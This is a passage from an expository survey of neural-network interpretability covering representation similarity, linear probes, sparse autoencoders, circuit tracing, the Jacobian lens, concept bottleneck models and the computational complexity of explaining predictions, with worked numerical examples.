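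The weights provide separate evidence. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) traces work on reordering back to at least 1990 and describes a 2022 conjecture that, after a suitable reordering, the straight line between two trained networks' weights usually passes only through networks that perform about as well. In the small network, reordering the swapped copy would keep the average from predicting zero. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found such lines between separately trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and between image transformers. Reordering alone was often not enough, so they also had to undo rotations and other changes that leave the function the same. Much of the apparent difference between these networks was therefore in how their weights represented the function. However, good average performance along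 the line doesn't show that the two networks would agree on unfamiliar inputs.

Superposition, in which each unit combines several features, can hide similarities between networks. Suppose one network's units combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while another's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Except at the ends of the list, both networks contain the same features, but the best match for any unit shares only one of its two features, so the correlation is 0.5. Longon and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to represent a network's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Comparing features instead of units raised the similarity sharply for toy models with 16 or 32 units, but not for those with 8, which had fewer features in common. Similarity also rose in the deep layers of image networks that differed only in their random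 initialization.

But similarity scores can be misleading. In the small network, the inputs (1, 3) and (5, 3) produce the activations (4, 0) and (8, 2). The cosine of the angle between these activations, a common measure of similarity, is 0.97. Multiplying the second unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes (8, 2) to (8, 20) and lowers the cosine to 0.37, although the network still computes the same function. Theiss and colleagues found that networks with the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity, and that networks with different functions can have highly correlated ones. They also proved that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that produce a function leaves only one possible pattern of similarity, which makes similarity a better guide to what the networks compute.

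Large networks can also look similar by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with the number of units even when two networks have nothing in common, and that reporting the best match among many layers gives deeper networks higher scores. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which inputs correspond in the two networks, recomputed the score each time, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but if one network treated two inputs as close neighbours, another was still more likely than chance to do so.

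Even when networks really are similar internally, they may not reason similarly. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models can contain the same task-relevant information without using it to reach their answers. It criticises earlier studies for averaging similarity over whole datasets without considering what the models did with the representations.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes weak universality, in which networks develop similar algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge on a common form. Recurring features and patterns of attention are better evidence for the weak version than for the strong one. The strong version would be more useful for interpretation, because researchers could more easily apply detailed findings about one network to others. Without it, a researcher who has identified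 a feature in one network still has to find the direction that represents it in the next.

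## Recovering named variables from a network, or building them in

The variables in a regression have names before the analyst fits the model, whereas researchers propose names for patterns in a neural network's activations after the network is trained. Each proposed name is a hypothesis, which may fit every example the researchers looked at and still be wrong about what the network does.

Researchers can check the name they give a pattern of activity in a network by using it to predict when the pattern will be active on new inputs, and by changing the pattern to see whether the output changes as the name implies. They can also choose the names first, by training a network to estimate variables that people have labelled and to base its predictions only on those estimates.

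### Linear probes

The simplest search for a named variable uses a linear probe, a regression that predicts a label from a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether one layer of a language model contains the information that a text is in Spanish. They label a few thousand texts by language, run the model on each one and record the layer's activations $h_1, \dots, h_m$. They then fit

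$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_j h_j$$

on some of the texts and check its predictions on the rest. If these are accurate, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to identify Spanish. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mention a 2023 study that used such probes to read places and dates from a language model.

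An accurate probe doesn't mean that the network uses the information. For example, suppose the small network from the previous section had a third hidden unit, $h_3 = \max(0, x_1)$, with an outgoing weight of zero. For positive inputs, $h_3$ equals $x_1$, so a probe recovers $x_1$ perfectly. But the prediction is still $h_1 - h_2$, so changing $h_3$ doesn't affect it.

Probes also have the same suppressor problem as other regressions. If one activation is a signal plus noise and another is the same noise alone, the best probe subtracts the second from the first. But the signal affects only the first, so a researcher who wants to raise the signal inside the network should change only that one. Subtracting the mean activations of weak-signal examples from those of strong-signal examples gives the right direction here, because the noise averages out and only the first activation differs.

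### What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do

A probe can find only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder searches without labels. Given the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of one layer, it first computes a strength for each feature $i$ in its dictionary and then adds up the features' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ in proportion to their strengths:

$$f_i = [\,\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_i\,]_+ , \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i \, \mathbf{d}_i .$$

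The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. In the version closest to the original, training chooses the vectors $\mathbf{e}_i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ and the numbers $b_i$ to minimise

$$\| \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises the use of features. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to set how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features. Every direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ has a length of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the strengths and doubling all the directions.

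In the toy model that stores three features in two units, the activations are (1, 0) when only the first feature is active. If the dictionary contains the three correct directions and $\lambda$ is 0.1, an exact reconstruction uses the first feature at strength 1 and has a loss of 0.1. A strength of 0.95 gives the lowest possible loss, $0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.0975$, so the autoencoder finds the right feature but makes it 5% too weak. A newer design called TopK avoids this bias by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Its disadvantage is that every input gets the same number of features, however simple the input is.

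Leask and colleagues applied eight autoencoders to one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 768 activations per layer. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features, but only 35 to 44 features were active at a time on average. The mean squared error of the reconstructed activations fell from 2.72 with the smallest dictionary to 1.14 with the largest.

No part of the training objective measures meaning. Researchers who use the method assume that each pattern a network uses is rare enough that a short list of patterns can describe any one input.

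### Labelling a feature and testing the label

Researchers usually label a feature the same way they label a hidden unit, by looking at the examples that activate it most. When there are tens of thousands of features, they usually have a language model write the labels. They can then score each label by giving it to a language model with new texts and asking which texts should activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that did not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

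Arithmetic allows a stricter check because researchers can list every possible case. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer Anthropic, all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had judged from text examples that one feature represented sums ending in 5. The full set of additions showed that it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both descriptions fit $36 + 59$, but only the first fits $37 + 58$. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes of this kind and expect labels for vaguer subjects, such as the different reasons for refusing a request, to be worse.

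The second test changes the feature. To move feature $i$ from strength $f_i$ to a new strength $f_i'$, a researcher replaces the activations with

$$\mathbf{h} + (f_i' - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the label is "Texas", lowering the feature should make answers that depend on Texas less likely and leave unrelated answers alone. In a regression nobody needs this experiment, because the coefficient already gives the effect of any change.

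### How far the features depend on the dictionary

Leask and colleagues tested and rejected the idea that a network has one correct list of features. If such a list existed, a large enough dictionary should find it, and a larger one should add nothing.

Part of the problem comes from the penalty. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction at right angles to the others. Six dictionary features are enough, and a blue square activates two of them at strength 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations. The blue and square directions add up to a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, so a single "blue square" feature gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, although the six colours and shapes are the simpler description.

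The researchers looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a first one. The second autoencoder's dictionary had only 2,304 entries, and about four were active for each feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers gave a language model the labels of a feature's parts and five candidate labels for the whole, and it chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong candidates came from random features, so a rough resemblance was often enough to identify the right label. The breakdown was also incomplete, explaining 55% of the variance in the feature directions.

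Larger dictionaries combine old entries and also add new ones. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match among the 768 features of the smallest dictionary. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits their task, though they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

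Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, which has about 50 times as many parameters, the share was 30% with autoencoders of 131,000 features.

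Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each one still had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features had good labels. One, whose label scored 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the closest feature in the second autoencoder was nearly unrelated to it. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder would not have found this feature.

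The instability depends on the method. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with the penalty $\lambda \sum_i f_i$ were more consistent than TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies used this penalty with smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 and found more than 90% of features in common. An unmatched feature may exist in the other dictionary as a combination of several entries, as the Einstein example suggests.

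Evidence on the other side comes from models whose true features are known. Longon and colleagues proved that if two networks mix the same features differently, an exact method will recover identical lists from both, provided that few features are active at a time and the mixing doesn't blur them too much. In their toy models, sparse autoencoders mostly recovered the true features. But the researchers gave each dictionary exactly as many entries as there were features, and nobody knows the right number for a language model, or whether there is one.

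Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. On that view, a single dictionary can't support a safety check that depends on having found every feature, but a finding about one well-tested feature remains valid.

### Tracing a computation

A list of features doesn't explain how a network gets from one to the next. Ameisen and colleagues traced these steps by building a replacement for part of the network. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and ordinary hidden layers, which process the information at each word. The researchers kept the attention layers and trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the output of the hidden layers using a small number of active features.

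For a single prompt, they then held fixed how much attention each word paid to the others. This makes the input to any feature $t$ a simple sum over the earlier features,

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s \, w_{s \to t} ,$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection, with further terms for the words of the prompt and for reconstruction errors. Each term can be read like a term in a regression. The weights hold only for that prompt, however, in the same way that the slopes of a small network hold only within one region.

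*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". The traced graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to raise the probability of "Austin". It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

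The researchers settled on their labels before testing them on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A label that only happened to fit the examples would be unlikely to pass this test.

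How much of a model's behaviour the method accounts for depends on the measure.

| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Next words on which the replacement agrees with the original, in a small 18-layer model | 50% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Inputs to the important steps that come from features instead of unexplained errors, in a representative graph | 80% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Influence on the output that can be followed back to the prompt through features alone, in the same graph | 61% | Ameisen and colleagues |
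| Prompts for which tracing gave satisfying insight, in Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter | Lindsey and colleagues |

The 50% figure excludes words that the original model predicted with high confidence, which are the easiest cases. The last figure is a judgement by the researchers who developed the method. For the prompts they analysed in detail, they also corrected the replacement model's errors so that its output matched the original's exactly. These corrections add unexplained terms to the graphs, and some graphs consist mostly of them. For instance, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters.

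Holding attention fixed causes a different kind of gap. When the model chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph included a feature for the position of the correct answer but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Even successful graphs are hard to read. After the researchers removed the less important parts, a graph often still had hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, and they grouped these by hand into simpler diagrams.

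A replacement model can also produce the right output through different steps from the original model's. The researchers checked for this by removing one feature at a time from the original model and comparing the effects on other features with the graph's predictions, which gave a rank correlation of 0.72. The predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers and much worse for later ones. The published cases are therefore good evidence that particular steps occur in particular prompts, but weaker evidence about the model as a whole, because Lindsey and colleagues selected them from their successes.

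### Concepts that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) presents a method that finds one direction for each entry in the model's vocabulary. Every direction therefore has a name before anyone looks at when it is active, which is closer to regression, where variables are named first.

The direction for a word is the one that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. To find it, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ of layer $\ell$ affects the activations of the final layer, and average this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

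$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final}}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_\ell} .$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction per word. The method is called the Jacobian lens because a table of slopes like $J_\ell$ is called a Jacobian. Like the average effect of 0.5 in the two-unit network, an average slope can differ from the slope in any particular case, so the words used to name these directions still need testing.

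The researchers tested the directions by swapping the strengths of two of them. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swapping that step for a random alternative produced the answer that fit the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A harder test applied the same swap to different questions about the same thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. It succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the size of the change.

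Gurnee and colleagues describe each activation with at most about 25 of these word directions, which together never account for more than 10% of the variance. Yet this small part seems to matter most for multi-step answers. They built probes for the unstated middle steps by subtracting average activations, then split each probe into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part explained only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the relevant word directions fixed, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. Most of what an accurate probe picks up may therefore have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

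The model also stores some information in more than one form. For eight passages whose language was never stated, the researchers replaced the direction for the true language with the direction for another, such as "Spanish" with "French". The model then identified a Spanish passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In the clinic's regression, by contrast, age enters the formula in one place, so changing it there changes everything that depends on it.

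Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens useful but not sufficient for monitoring a model. A well-practised behaviour might bypass the word directions, as the Spanish continuation did. The basic method also covers only concepts that match a single vocabulary entry, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the finding "an important step towards interpretability in LLMs". Their reservations mainly concern the comparison with human consciousness, but they also suspect that 25 overstates the number of separate concepts, since several words can describe one idea. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability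 at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the critical study by Leask and colleagues, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, which outsiders can inspect in ways they can't inspect the Claude models.

### Concept bottleneck models

Instead of searching for named variables after training, designers can require a network to use them. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and others described under that name in 2020, one network predicts a list of labelled concepts from the input, and a second, usually simple model predicts the outcome from those concepts alone:

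$$\hat{\mathbf{c}} = g(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \hat{y} = q(\hat{\mathbf{c}}) .$$

For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the outcome might be the severity of arthritis. Radiologists have to label these concepts in the training images. If $q$ is a regression, a physician can read its coefficients in the usual way, and can correct a wrong concept score and see how the prediction changes.

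Researchers name the concepts before fitting the model, as they do with measured variables, but each concept score is still a prediction. The network $g$ that produces it has unnamed hidden units, like any other neural network. A reader can therefore see from the model how bone spurs affect the outcome, but not how the network recognised them.

Designers can train the two parts separately or together. Joint training minimises

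$$\text{outcome error} + \lambda \times \text{concept error} ,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes the network follow the labels more closely. Separate training fits $q$ to the radiologists' own labels, so the outcome can't influence what the concept scores mean.

### How extra information leaks through

Joint training can cause leakage, in which a concept score carries information about something other than the concept it is named for. Suppose a network predicts whether a patient needs surgery, which depends on both bone spurs and bone density, but bone density isn't on the list of concepts. For patients who have bone spurs, the network could learn to give a bone-spur score of 0.99 if their density is low and 0.90 if it is normal. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept looks almost perfectly accurate. Giving the patients with normal density 0.90 instead of 0.99 raises their error only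 from 0.01 to 0.11 under a standard measure, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

The outcome model can then use the difference. If $s$ is the score for bone spurs and the formula is

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = 50\,s - 47.25 ,$$

a score of 0.90 gives a surgery probability of about 10%, and a score of 0.99 gives about 90%. Read normally, the coefficient would mean that bone spurs multiply the odds of surgery by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. In fact the formula mostly separates patients by bone density. The leak also spoils corrections. If a physician confirms that a patient with a score of 0.90 has bone spurs and enters a 1, the probability jumps from 10% to 94%, although the physician has only agreed with the network.

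Leakage can occur without joint training. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and others, 2021) describes a case with handwritten digits. The only concepts were whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and the task was to tell whether other digits were odd or even. Both correct labels were always "no", so they couldn't help with the task, but the scores for the two concepts predicted the answer better than chance. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the exact size of a low score carries information about the digit's shape.

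Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the X-ray example. The model would then treat patients with low and normal bone density alike, and its accuracy would fall unless the designers added density to the list. Rounding does not fully prevent leaks under joint training, because the network may learn to get an unimportant concept wrong when the error helps predict the outcome.

A simple test for leakage is to fit the best outcome model to the radiologists' labels and compare it with one fitted to the scores. If the scores predict the outcome better on new patients, they must contain information that the labels don't. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and others (2025) proposed measures based on information theory for two kinds of leakage: information a score contains about the outcome beyond its own concept, and information it contains about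 other concepts.

### Language models built to be easier to read

Concept bottlenecks are harder to apply to language models, because no list of concepts covers everything a text might be about. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, by Sun and others (2025), uses a full bottleneck to classify texts. To generate text, it places a layer of named concepts beside a layer of unnamed units, which training discourages from duplicating the concepts. The unnamed units make the model more capable, but the named concepts are then only part of what determines each word.

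Training can also strengthen named concepts in an existing model. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted tasks also improved, although they hadn't trained that behaviour, and the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honest" became active during those tasks. Removing those directions largely undid the improvement, which suggests the model was using them. Unlike a bottleneck, this method doesn't prevent the model from using unnamed information.

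A different approach reduces the number of connections and leaves the naming until later. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and others at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so each unit received input from only a few others. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task when they replaced the activation of each unit outside that part with its average. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

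One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The part of the network that did this included one hidden unit that responded to any quotation mark and another whose activation differed between single and double marks. An attention head used the first unit to find the opening mark and copied the value of the second to the end of the text. The researchers still had to name both units after training, so the names remain hypotheses, but with so few connections they could check each one directly. The sparse models were small and needed far more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability, so the approach is so far impractical for the largest language models.

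## How hard it is to explain one prediction exactly

When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know which facts settled the decision, or what would have reversed it. The answers can be computed from the model's formula, but how much computation this takes depends on the type of model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models on this basis. It counts one type of model as more interpretable than another, for a particular question, if the question belongs to an easier class of computing problems for that type.

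### Three questions about a decision

Barceló and colleagues consider models whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output is yes or no. In their example, an imaginary journal lets a machine reject papers. The editor could tell an author that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance. This explanation gives the smallest change, meaning the fewest inputs that must switch to reverse the decision.

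The editor could also reply that the journal rejects every paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two facts form a sufficient set, meaning that as long as they hold, no change to the other inputs can alter the decision. The set of all inputs is always sufficient but explains nothing, so smaller sufficient sets are more useful.

Finally, the editor could reply that the journal accepts only one in 20 papers that don't cite it. This answer requires counting completions, which means fixing a few inputs and counting how many of the possible ways to fill in the rest lead to acceptance.

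### The answers for a linear classifier

Suppose that a bank approves a loan if

$$5x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 - 4x_4 - 3 \ge 0 ,$$

where the inputs record whether the applicant has a steady income ($x_1$), owns a home ($x_2$), has savings ($x_3$) and has missed a payment ($x_4$). The weights are invented. An applicant with a steady income and a home, no savings and no missed payments has the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and a score of 5, so the bank approves the loan.

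| Input | Value | Effect of switching it on the score | Most it could lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 1 | −5 | 5 |
| Home | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| Savings | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 0 | −4 | 4 |

If all four inputs were free to vary, the score could fall by 12, from 5 to −7. The bank still approves the loan if the score falls by up to 5, so a sufficient set has to prevent at least 7 of the 12. Fixing any single input prevents less than that, but fixing income and missed payments, which have the two largest entries, prevents 9. With a steady income and no missed payment, the lowest possible score is $5 - 3 = 2$, so the bank approves the loan whatever the other inputs are.

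The ranking finds one smallest sufficient set, but there may be others. Income and a home prevent a fall of 8, and a home and no missed payment prevent exactly 7, so either pair also guarantees approval. If a model has 20 inputs of equal weight and approves anyone with at least ten of them, an applicant with all 20 has 184,756 smallest sufficient sets. A bank could truthfully report any one of these, so the explanation an applicant receives depends partly on which one the bank chooses.

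The same ranking shows the smallest change that would reverse the approval. The score has to fall by more than 5. Losing the steady income lowers it to exactly 0, which is still an approval, so at least two inputs have to change.

If only the steady income is fixed, the other three inputs have eight possible combinations, and seven of them lead to approval. The exception is an applicant with a missed payment, no home and no savings, whose score is −2.

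Ranking works because the model is additive, so nobody has to try combinations. With 1,000 inputs, a computer only has to sort 1,000 numbers.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

In a network, the effect of switching one input can depend on all the others. Suppose that a museum needs a guard at one end, at least, of every corridor. Let $x_u$ be 1 if there is a guard at junction $u$, and build a network with one hidden unit for each corridor:

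$$\text{score} = - \sum_{\text{corridors } (u,v)} [\, 1 - x_u - x_v \,]_+ .$$

A hidden unit is 1 if its corridor has no guard at either end, and 0 otherwise. The score is minus the number of unguarded corridors. The network outputs yes if the score is at least 0, which happens only when every corridor is guarded. With no guards, the output is no, and the smallest change that turns it into a yes is adding the fewest guards that can cover every corridor.

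Computer scientists call this puzzle vertex cover, and it is NP-complete. A fast method for finding the smallest change in every network would solve every vertex cover puzzle quickly, and therefore every problem in NP. No one has found such a method. Ranking the inputs doesn't help, because how much a guard adds to the score depends on where the others stand. If three corridors form a triangle, the first guard raises the score by 2, the second by 1 and the third by 0.

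The proof by Barceló and colleagues also uses vertex cover, but their construction is more general. The unit $[1 - x]_+$ computes "not $x$", and $[x_1 + x_2 - 1]_+$ computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$". Combinations of these two operations can express any logical formula, so a network can compute any formula without being much larger than the formula itself.

### The results for both types of model

A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A problem is in NP if a yes answer can be checked quickly given the right evidence. For example, a claim that three particular changes would reverse a decision can be checked by making the changes and running the model. A problem is in coNP if a no answer can be checked quickly in the same way, as when one rejected applicant with a steady income shows that a steady income doesn't guarantee approval.

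Finding a small sufficient set in a network combines both difficulties, since one has to find the set and then rule out every counterexample to it. Such problems belong to the class $\Sigma_2^p$, and most researchers believe they would remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. The corresponding counting problems belong to the class #P, which researchers believe is harder still. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class.

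| Question | Linear classifier | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Can at most $k$ changes reverse the decision? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Does this set of inputs guarantee the decision? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Does any set of at most $k$ inputs guarantee it? | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many completions give a yes? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The results for networks hold even when there are only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues also used a finer classification of hard problems to study networks whose weights don't have too many digits. If an unproved assumption about that classification is true, finding the smallest change in these networks is harder with 36 layers than with six.

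### What the comparison leaves out

Counting is in the hardest class for both types of model, but an efficient method can approximate the count for a linear classifier to within any chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for networks, because it could distinguish a count of zero from a count of one and would therefore solve the logic puzzle efficiently.

This difference matters less in practice because an analyst can estimate the share of approvals by running the model many times with the free inputs filled in at random. By a standard bound, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, for any model and any number of inputs. If approvals are so rare that none turns up, sampling can't show whether any exist. A bank would seldom need to know whether the share is zero or one in a trillion, but an engineer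 checking that a system never does something dangerous might.

These results all concern the worst case. Training may never produce a network that contains a hard puzzle, and some puzzles are easy. For example, if $k$ guards are enough to cover the museum, a known method solves the puzzle in a number of steps that is about $2^k$ times the size of the museum, which is manageable for 20 guards.

The results also don't measure how well people understand a model, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that they do. For decision trees, counting takes polynomial time but finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-complete, so neither trees nor linear classifiers are easier to explain overall. Yet in the experiment by Slack and others, people did better with a small decision tree than with a regression. They only had to run the model, which a computer can do easily with any of the three types.

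### Explanations that hold most of the time

Sufficient sets are often too long to be useful because they have to rule out every exception. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an extreme example with 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1. One input has a weight of 1,000, the rest have a weight of 1, and the answer is yes if the weighted total is at least 1,250. To guarantee a yes, a sufficient set must include the heavy input and 250 others. But if the 999 light inputs are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, about 500 of them will be 1. Fewer than 250 would be almost 16 standard deviations below the average, so the heavy input alone gives a yes with a probability above 99.9999%.

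Finding the smallest set of inputs that reaches an exact probability is hard even for a linear model, because it requires counting. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this by relaxing the target slightly. A customer who asks for an explanation that holds for 95% of applicants is unlikely to mind if it holds for 94.9997%. Their method picks a random target close to the requested one, ranks the inputs as before, and uses sampling to estimate how many it needs. The random target makes it unlikely that two candidate sets fall too close to the target to tell apart.

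No comparable method exists for decision trees or neural networks under standard assumptions. Even the method for linear models needs more than 100 million random samples at each step when there are 500 inputs, a tolerance of ten percentage points and a 1% chance of failure. It also assumes that every free input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Real applicants don't vary like that, and the researchers don't know how to extend their ranking argument to inputs with different probabilities.

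For networks, even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that, for a network with $n$ inputs, approximating the smallest probabilistic set to within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ is NP-hard for every $\epsilon > 0$. The set of all inputs is at most $n$ times too large, so no fast method can guarantee a much better result than that unless P = NP.

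The theorem doesn't limit how fast a heuristic can run on ordinary networks, as its authors acknowledge. They propose training the network to produce the explanation itself. Their networks have two outputs, a prediction and a set of inputs, and training minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{insufficiency} + \xi \times \text{size of the set} .$$

The procedure measures insufficiency by keeping the chosen inputs, replacing the others and checking whether the prediction stays the same. In tests on images and text, these networks produced short sets faster than methods that search after training, with similar accuracy. But training only encourages sufficiency, so a user who needs a guarantee still has to verify each set.

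### Explaining the whole model

Linear models have less of an advantage when an explanation must cover all decisions at once. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a global sufficient set as a set of inputs that determines the decision in every possible case. In the loan example, it contains all four inputs, because each can change the decision for some applicant. For instance, savings determine the decision for an applicant with a steady income, a missed payment and no home.

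Checking whether a set is globally sufficient is coNP-complete for both linear models and neural networks. If all the weights are whole numbers and one input has a weight of 1, that input matters only if the rest of the formula can add up to exactly −1. Checking whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is a well-known hard problem, at least when the numbers have many digits. So a reader can easily see how large a coefficient is, but may not be able to tell whether it ever changes a decision.

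Finding a network's smallest global set, however, is coNP-complete, which is easier than the $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem of finding its smallest set for one case. Every model has only one global set from which nothing can be removed, so there are no alternatives to search through.

Allowing exceptions makes global explanations easier again. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) scores a set of inputs by the average chance that two cases with the same values for those inputs get the same decision. Adding an input never lowers this average, so an analyst can start with all the inputs and remove them one at a time until any further removal would bring the average below a chosen threshold. On a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network.

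The procedure can fail for a single case, because adding an input can make an explanation worse. With the steady income fixed, seven of the eight possible applicants (87.5%) get a loan. If the absence of savings is also fixed, only three of the remaining four (75%) do. For networks, finding even an irreducible set for one case is NP-hard on a fixed dataset. The tractable result therefore helps an auditor who wants to describe the model's usual behaviour, but not an applicant who wants a reason for one rejection.

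### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Practitioners rarely compute sufficient sets for networks. They more often use attribution methods, post-hoc explanations that assign each input a numerical share of a prediction. Many of these methods build on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation.

To calculate it, imagine revealing a patient's inputs one at a time and updating the expected prediction after each. An input's Shapley value is the change when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. In a linear regression with independent inputs, the expected prediction after revealing the inputs in a set $R$ is

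$$v(R) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in R} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin R} \beta_j \mu_j ,$$

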